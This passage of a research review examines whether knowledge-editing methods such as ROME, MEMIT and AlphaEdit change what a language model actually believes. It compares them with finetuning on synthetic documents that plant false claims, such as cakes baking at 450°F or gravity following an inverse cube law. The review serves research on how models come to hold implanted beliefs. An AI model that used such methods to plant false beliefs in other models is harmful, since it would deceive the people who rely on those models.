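RLEdit and UltraEdit show the gap between free generation and choice that Liu and colleagues describe and Gu and colleagues call "surface compliance". RLEdit raised the free-generation score by 54 points but the choice score by only 8. Probabilities also predicted choice poorly. On average, RLEdit made the edit target far more probable than the old answer, but the model still chose the target less than half the time.

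AlphaEdit shows no gap, which counts against generalizing to all editors. It also did best in Liu and colleagues' fact-checking test with Llama, on three of the four datasets. Still, on ZsRE with the same Llama model, they found a drop from 94.2% to 70.9%. They had made twice as many edits and asked a different question. In the choice test, the edit target is one of the options, and the model might prefer it just because the edit linked it to the name. So AlphaEdit's 79.4% shows that its edits affect more than the next word, but not that the model uses the meaning of the edited sentence.

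The exact choice figures need some caution because Gu and colleagues do not state which version of the test produced them. They ran it both with the two answers alone and with a third option, "I am uncertain / not sure". When analyzing the same experiment, they count moves into and out of "uncertain", which suggests the figures come from the three-option version. Blind guessing would then give 33%, about what the unedited model scored.

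The test format also affects scores considerably. In a separate check, the unedited model chose the edit target in 38% to 41% of cases with two options and 50% to 51% with three, a larger difference than the gain from RLEdit or UltraEdit. Elsewhere in the paper, Gu and colleagues say both editors scored below the unedited model, and they are inconsistent about which items some results cover. It is therefore unclear whether the two editors slightly improved or slightly worsened results on the choice test, but both scored far below their free-generation results.

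### Editing again and adding evidence to the prompt

Gu and colleagues then edited the same facts twice more. The second round replaced each true answer with a false one (Karl Ludwig Harding for 14 Irene), and the third restored the true answer. With AlphaEdit, the model chose the current edit target in 79.4% of cases after the first round, 56.6% after the second and 56.8% after the third. The rate fell from 41.9% to 8.4% and then rose to 27.8% with RLEdit, and fell from 37.3% to 8.0% and then rose to 34.2% with UltraEdit.

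None of the editors returned to its first-round score. Gu and colleagues attribute this to residues that conflicting edits leave in the weights. But by the third round, each model had received 3,000 edits instead of 1,000. The number of edits could explain some of the loss, since there was no comparison model that received 3,000 edits to different facts.

They also added short passages to the prompt. Some of these, written by the unedited model, supported the old answer. One describes 14 Irene as a radioactive isotope with a half-life of 2.1 million years and credits Aubert with the discovery. With passages like this, the AlphaEdit model chose the edit target in 5.9% of cases, down from 79.4%. Irrelevant passages lowered the figure only to 69.4%, and passages supporting a third, false answer lowered it to 53.6%.

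The AlphaEdit model's fall to 5.9% may partly reflect the prompt, which told the model to use the given information. Passages also moved the unedited model a long way. When they supported the edit target, its share of choices for that answer rose from 33.7% to 88.5%, so a few sentences in the prompt can also override what a model learned in pretraining. Still, passages for the old answer moved the AlphaEdit model much further than the unedited one, whose share fell only from 33.7% to 14.0%. The unedited model had less far to fall, but it still chose the edit target, which was the true answer, more than twice as often as the AlphaEdit model did.

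## Whether shortcuts explain the failures

Liu and colleagues think edited models fail both tests because the editing method forces the new answer without relying on the meaning of the sentence. They argue for this by comparing edits with adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an input that make a neural network give a wrong output.

### The comparison with adversarial attacks

Suppose an image classifier correctly labels a photo of a panda. We could change the label to "gibbon" by replacing the photo with one of a gibbon. We could also make a tiny change to every pixel, each computed to make "gibbon" more likely. People would still see a panda, but the classifier would output "gibbon". This works because the classifier contains shortcuts, which link patterns in the pixels to labels regardless of what the picture shows.

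From there the argument has four steps:

1. An attack and an edit have the same aim, to steer a network's output to a chosen target with a small change. The attack changes the input, and the edit changes the weights.
2. Attacks show that such a change can succeed without using meaning.
3. Nothing in the editing objective prevents this. It favours "English" after the edited prompt and has no term for queries about Darrieux where "English" is wrong.
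4. Editors will therefore tend to use shortcuts, and the more narrowly they aim at one token and one answer, the less of the sentence's meaning they will capture.

Liu and colleagues conclude that precision and full meaning are conflicting goals. They consider the conflict intrinsic to locate-then-edit methods, so they do not expect larger models or better regularization to remove it.

The comparison fits one part of the procedure very well, since the gradient descent that finds the new value for Darrieux is much like an adversarial attack that alters a hidden state instead of a photo.

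However, the noise in an attack has to be too small to turn the panda into a gibbon, so it can't work by changing what the picture shows. An edit has no such restriction, and the easiest way to make a model output "English" might be to change how it represents her mother tongue. Only experiments can show whether an editor does this. Edits also generalize more than one would expect from meaningless noise. ROME's edits held on nearly all paraphrases in GPT-J, and MEMIT's often changed Llama's true-or-false verdicts.

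The third step is correct about the objective, but the lack of negative examples can't be the whole explanation. Documents that all present a claim as true also lack negative examples, yet training on them can produce knowledge that a model uses widely, as the finetuning results below show.

### From wrong answers to a cause inside the model

Both tests record what edited models output, but whether the models use shortcuts depends on how they produce that output, and Liu and colleagues did not examine the models' internals. They also didn't test finetuned models or models given the new fact in the prompt, so their results can't show whether the failures come from precise editing or from any attempt to teach a model a fact from one short sentence. They write that edits are "likely" based on shortcuts, but also that progress in the field is "illusory".

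The simplest shortcut, a direct link from "Darrieux" to "English", doesn't fit all of the reported results. If editing created only such a link, the models would give the edit target after negated queries on every dataset, but the Llama models rarely did so on Wiki-CounterFact. A more direct test would be to ask an edited model about Darrieux's profession or birthplace and count how often it answers "English". A high count would be hard to explain without a shortcut, and general trouble with negation could not produce it.

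Zhang and colleagues had already proposed a similar diagnosis in *Uncovering Overfitting in Large Language Model Editing* (2025). They found that edited models give the edit target too high a probability, including on questions where it is not the answer, and that this makes them worse at multi-step reasoning questions. They attributed this to the direct link that editors train between the prompt and the target. The term "overfitting" is less specific about the mechanism than "shortcut", and it suggests a milder conclusion, since overfitting is often a matter of degree.

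Zhang and colleagues designed LTI to reduce overfitting, and Liu and colleagues included MEMIT-LTI among the nine methods they tested. If overfitting caused both failures, MEMIT-LTI should do better than plain MEMIT on both tests. With Llama, it did slightly better on negation. The rate of wrong "English"-type answers to negated queries fell on all four datasets, for example from 69.4% to 66.9% on Multi-CounterFact. But it did worse on the true-or-false test, where accuracy fell on all four datasets, from 64.6% to 54.4% on Multi-CounterFact. So either LTI does not reduce overfitting much, or the two tests measure partly different problems.

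### Edits that fail in ordinary question answering

Other studies found large failures without using negation or fact-checking. *The Mirage of Model Editing* used six editing methods to correct Llama-2-7b-chat's wrong answers to questions from three standard question-answering datasets. After editing, the model answered only 38.5% of these questions correctly on average, compared with the 96.8% that earlier work had reported. The model had to answer freely after a short instruction, and another language model judged the answers.

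Scores varied widely between methods. ROME and MEMIT, the locate-then-edit methods that Liu and colleagues criticize, scored 58.5% and 55.2%, well above the average. GRACE and WISE, which store new facts in added modules, scored 1.2% and 21.6%.

Much of the gap between 38.5% and 96.8% comes from teacher forcing, which supplies the correct tokens and stops the answer at the correct length. The study separated these effects on 3,000 questions with Llama-3-8b. In the table, each row changes one thing from the row above. FT-M is a finetuning method.

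| How the test was run | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher forcing, share of matching tokens | 100% | 98.5% | 96.5% |
| Free generation, cut at the correct length | 100% | 96.7% | 92.9% |
| The same, with a language model as judge | 100% | 95.4% | 88.6% |
| The model decides when to stop | 20.2% | 47.8% | 46.1% |
| The same, with an instruction in the prompt | 52.8% | 55.6% | 52.9% |

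Feeding in the correct tokens made little difference to these three methods. Most of the loss came when the model had to stop by itself. One edited model correctly answered "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" and then kept repeating the name. Another correctly gave April 1st as the end of April Fools' Day but continued with "ends at noon on April 2nd".

This looks like the result of an editing objective that covers only the words of the answer, not what follows them. In that respect it supports Liu and colleagues' complaint that the objective is too narrow. But FT-M lost more than ROME or MEMIT when nothing stopped the output, so the problem is not specific to locate-then-edit methods. The edited models also seem to fail more because they keep generating text after the answer than because they get the meaning wrong.

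These results are for single edits. After 1,000 edits in a row, models edited with ROME or MEMIT answered almost nothing correctly, while those edited with FT-M still averaged 40.5% across three models. Liu and colleagues made 2,000 edits, but their test was less extreme than that number suggests because they edited in batches of 100 and protected earlier edits.

### How the old fact comes back

Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, studied the opposite error to the one in the negation test. Their edited models gave the old answer instead of the new one when text related to the old answer came before the ordinary query. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, AlphaEdit had an efficacy of 100%, but the model went back to the old answer in 35% to 73% of the test cases, depending on the kind of text. The range was 38% to 62% for ROME and 29% to 49% for finetuning.

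Xie and colleagues built the test set from cases in which models edited with ROME, MEMIT or MEND had already reverted to the old answer, so these figures are not typical failure rates. This selection may make finetuning look better than it is, because the cases were not chosen from finetuned models' failures. Finetuning also did more damage to unrelated facts.

Xie and colleagues looked for the cause by running the same edited model with and without the extra text and swapping hidden states between the two runs. In the earlier layers, the extra text weakened the new answer at the last token of the subject, but the old answer did not build up there. In later layers, certain attention heads brought the old answer to the end of the prompt, where the model picks its next word. Switching off these heads in Llama models edited with ROME lowered the average probability of the old answer from 57.2%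 to 35.6% and raised that of the new answer from 16.5% to 20.7%. The heads therefore contribute to the failure, but the old answer was still more probable on average without them.

An edit that made a model say "English" whenever the name appeared would not fail like this. The results of Xie and colleagues fit better with the way editors use keys. Text before the name can change the key but a later "not" cannot, so the same edit could be too weak in one prompt and too strong in another. This explanation is an inference from the architecture, and moving the same words from before the name to after it would be a good test.

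*One Mask to Rule Them All* provides the most direct evidence that different edits share a mechanism. A single mask over a small share of the edited weights reversed most edits, including edits it was not trained on. When the researchers kept the mask in place during editing, ROME's success rate fell from 98% to 38%. They concluded that ROME and MEMIT use excess attention to suppress old facts instead of overwriting them.

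This supports part of the shortcut explanation, because if unrelated edits all depend on the same few weights, their effect comes largely from something other than the content of each fact. A shared mechanism could still carry meaning, though, as the attention heads that retrieve ordinary facts do. It is less surprising that the old fact survives, because ROME changes only one layer and leaves whatever the other layers store. The evidence is also uneven across models. In GPT-2 XL, the average probability of the answer was 4.5% for original facts before editing and 87% for edited facts afterwards. In the newer Llama 3.2, both averages were far below 1%, and the difference between them was much smaller relative to the spread.

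### Whether finetuning avoids the problem

If the conflict between precision and meaning is inherent in precise editing, a less precise method should do better. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) compared AlphaEdit with synthetic document finetuning, which trains a model on many generated documents that presuppose a new fact. They taught 24 false claims to Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time, and checked whether it used them in related tasks. For example, after learning that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, the model had to write code for a smart oven, answer questions about safety in commercial bakeries and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget.

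AlphaEdit did poorly throughout. It often taught the model one aspect or consequence of the claim without producing a coherent set of beliefs. Finetuning usually succeeded, and the model often defended the claim when another model argued against it. The exceptions were claims that contradict basic knowledge of the world. A model taught that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to find errors in a text.

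This is some of the best evidence that locate-then-edit methods produce shallow changes, and it comes from a model about nine times the size of Liu and colleagues' models. But the comparison put AlphaEdit at a disadvantage. Each claim was a story of several paragraphs, which Slocum and colleagues had to break into single-sentence edits with a subject, an old object and a new object. Some edits had long phrases in place of names, such as "The 2022 Kansas abortion amendment", and the researchers found it difficult to keep them short without losing the context. Finetuning, by contrast, used 40,000 documents per claim, or about 20 million tokens. Slocum and colleagues also tried giving AlphaEdit many rewordings of each sentence, which brought no consistent improvement. Still, AlphaEdit's failure with a complicated story doesn't show that it would fail with a simple fact like a person's mother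 tongue.

Their finetuning experiments provide more evidence about the cause. In one, they kept the number of documents at 40,000 and varied how diverse the documents were. When all the texts paraphrased the same description, the model did about as well on direct questions as with diverse texts, but much worse at using the claim in related tasks. So narrow training material can produce shallow knowledge even without a locate-then-edit method, and a typical edit uses only a single sentence.

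Another experiment by Slocum and colleagues limited how complicated a change finetuning could make to each weight matrix. It lowered the rank of the adapters, which sets this limit, from the usual 64 to 1, the lowest possible. Finetuning then did much worse after one pass through the documents but recovered strong results after ten. ROME's changes also have rank 1, though they affect only one matrix, while adapters usually change many. Still, the result makes it unlikely that small changes to the weights necessarily miss the meaning of a fact.

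There is some support here for a trade-off with precision in behavior, because the finetuned models tended to bring up what they had learned where it didn't belong. One model had learned a false story about the approval of Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, and mentioned the drug when asked how regulators assess treatments for rare neurological diseases. Mixing in ordinary web text and putting a special marker at the start of each document greatly reduced this, with little loss of belief in the claim. The problem therefore looks more like a side effect that researchers can reduce than a fundamental conflict.

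Models finetuned on text that denies a claim can also come to believe it. When Slocum and colleagues began every document with a notice that its content was false, belief fell only for the most implausible claims. Mayne and colleagues also found that warnings worked poorly, although negation inside the claim worked far better. This failure is therefore not unique to precise editing, even if the negated edits that Liu and colleagues tried are a particularly bad case of it.

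### The case for better editors

Some researchers think the goal of precise editing is sound and the methods are at fault. *The Mirage of Model Editing* took this view a month before Liu and colleagues' preprint appeared. *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) argued that finetuning had a bad reputation among editing researchers because they ran it in an odd way. They trained the model on one fact until it had memorized it, then moved on to the next, so later facts overwrote earlier ones. Normal finetuning goes through the whole set of facts several times.

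In a test of 1,000 ZsRE edits on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, switching to the normal order raised FT-M's success rate from 75.3% to 99.7%, and from 67.2% to 91.8% on paraphrases. The success rate of another method, AdaLoRA, rose from 3.8% to 90.5%. Yang and colleagues then tried finetuning different parts of the model and built an editor, LocFT-BF, that usually changes a single matrix in one layer. They report that it beats the best earlier editors by an average of 34% in success rate and can handle 100,000 edits and models with 72 billion parameters without harming general abilities.

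In their search for the best place to edit, finetuning almost any part of almost any layer gave near-perfect success on the edited questions, while performance on paraphrases varied a lot from place to place. Liu and colleagues blame the practice of searching for the "decisive" position that best steers the output. But if nearly every position can force the answer, the choice of position matters less than they suggest. The result also partly supports them, because it shows that a high success rate is weak evidence of what a model has learned.

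The tests of LocFT-BF do not yet address their criticism. Yang and colleagues measured success on the edited questions, success on paraphrases, and general abilities such as mathematics and translation. A model that had only linked each subject to its new answer could do well on all three. LocFT-BF also trains on one question and answer per fact, so its training material is as narrow as that of the methods it outperforms. On CounterFact, even the corrected version of FT-M scored only 75.1% on paraphrases with Llama and 35.4% with Qwen. Testing LocFT-BF on the negated and true-or-false queries would take little effort and would show whether the failures come from locate-then-edit methods or from one-sentence training.

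Interference between edits, which does not depend on shortcuts, may also partly explain the failures of locate-then-edit methods. *Diagnosing Hidden Instabilities in Model Editing via Uncertainty Quantification* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows theoretically that edits based on least squares can't, in general, be kept separate from unrelated activity in the model, and that the interference builds up with each edit. In the paper's experiments, other methods that update the weights also made models more uncertain. On this account, locate-then-edit methods are less precise than Liu and colleagues assume.

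### What was new in the two tests

Liu and colleagues write that existing benchmarks systematically overlook negative cases, which is true of the three standard scores but not of the field as a whole. De Cao, Aziz and Titov edited a fact-checking model in 2021, but they edited the verdict itself, so their work did not test whether an edited fact carries over to another kind of question. Mitchell and colleagues did test this in 2022 with SERAC, an editor that keeps its edits in a separate memory. They edited the answer to a question and then asked a true-or-false question about the same fact, sometimes with "False" as the right answer. Huang and colleagues' yes-or-no questions from 2024 also included some whose right answer was no.

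Liu and colleagues say their work is simpler than earlier critiques, which used multi-step reasoning, misleading context or long free-form answers. A model can fail at any of these for reasons unrelated to the edit. A single "not" seems a cleaner test, though unedited models also have trouble with it. The NP condition is probably the most original part of the work, because Seo and colleagues' negated edits could succeed even if the model ignored the "not".
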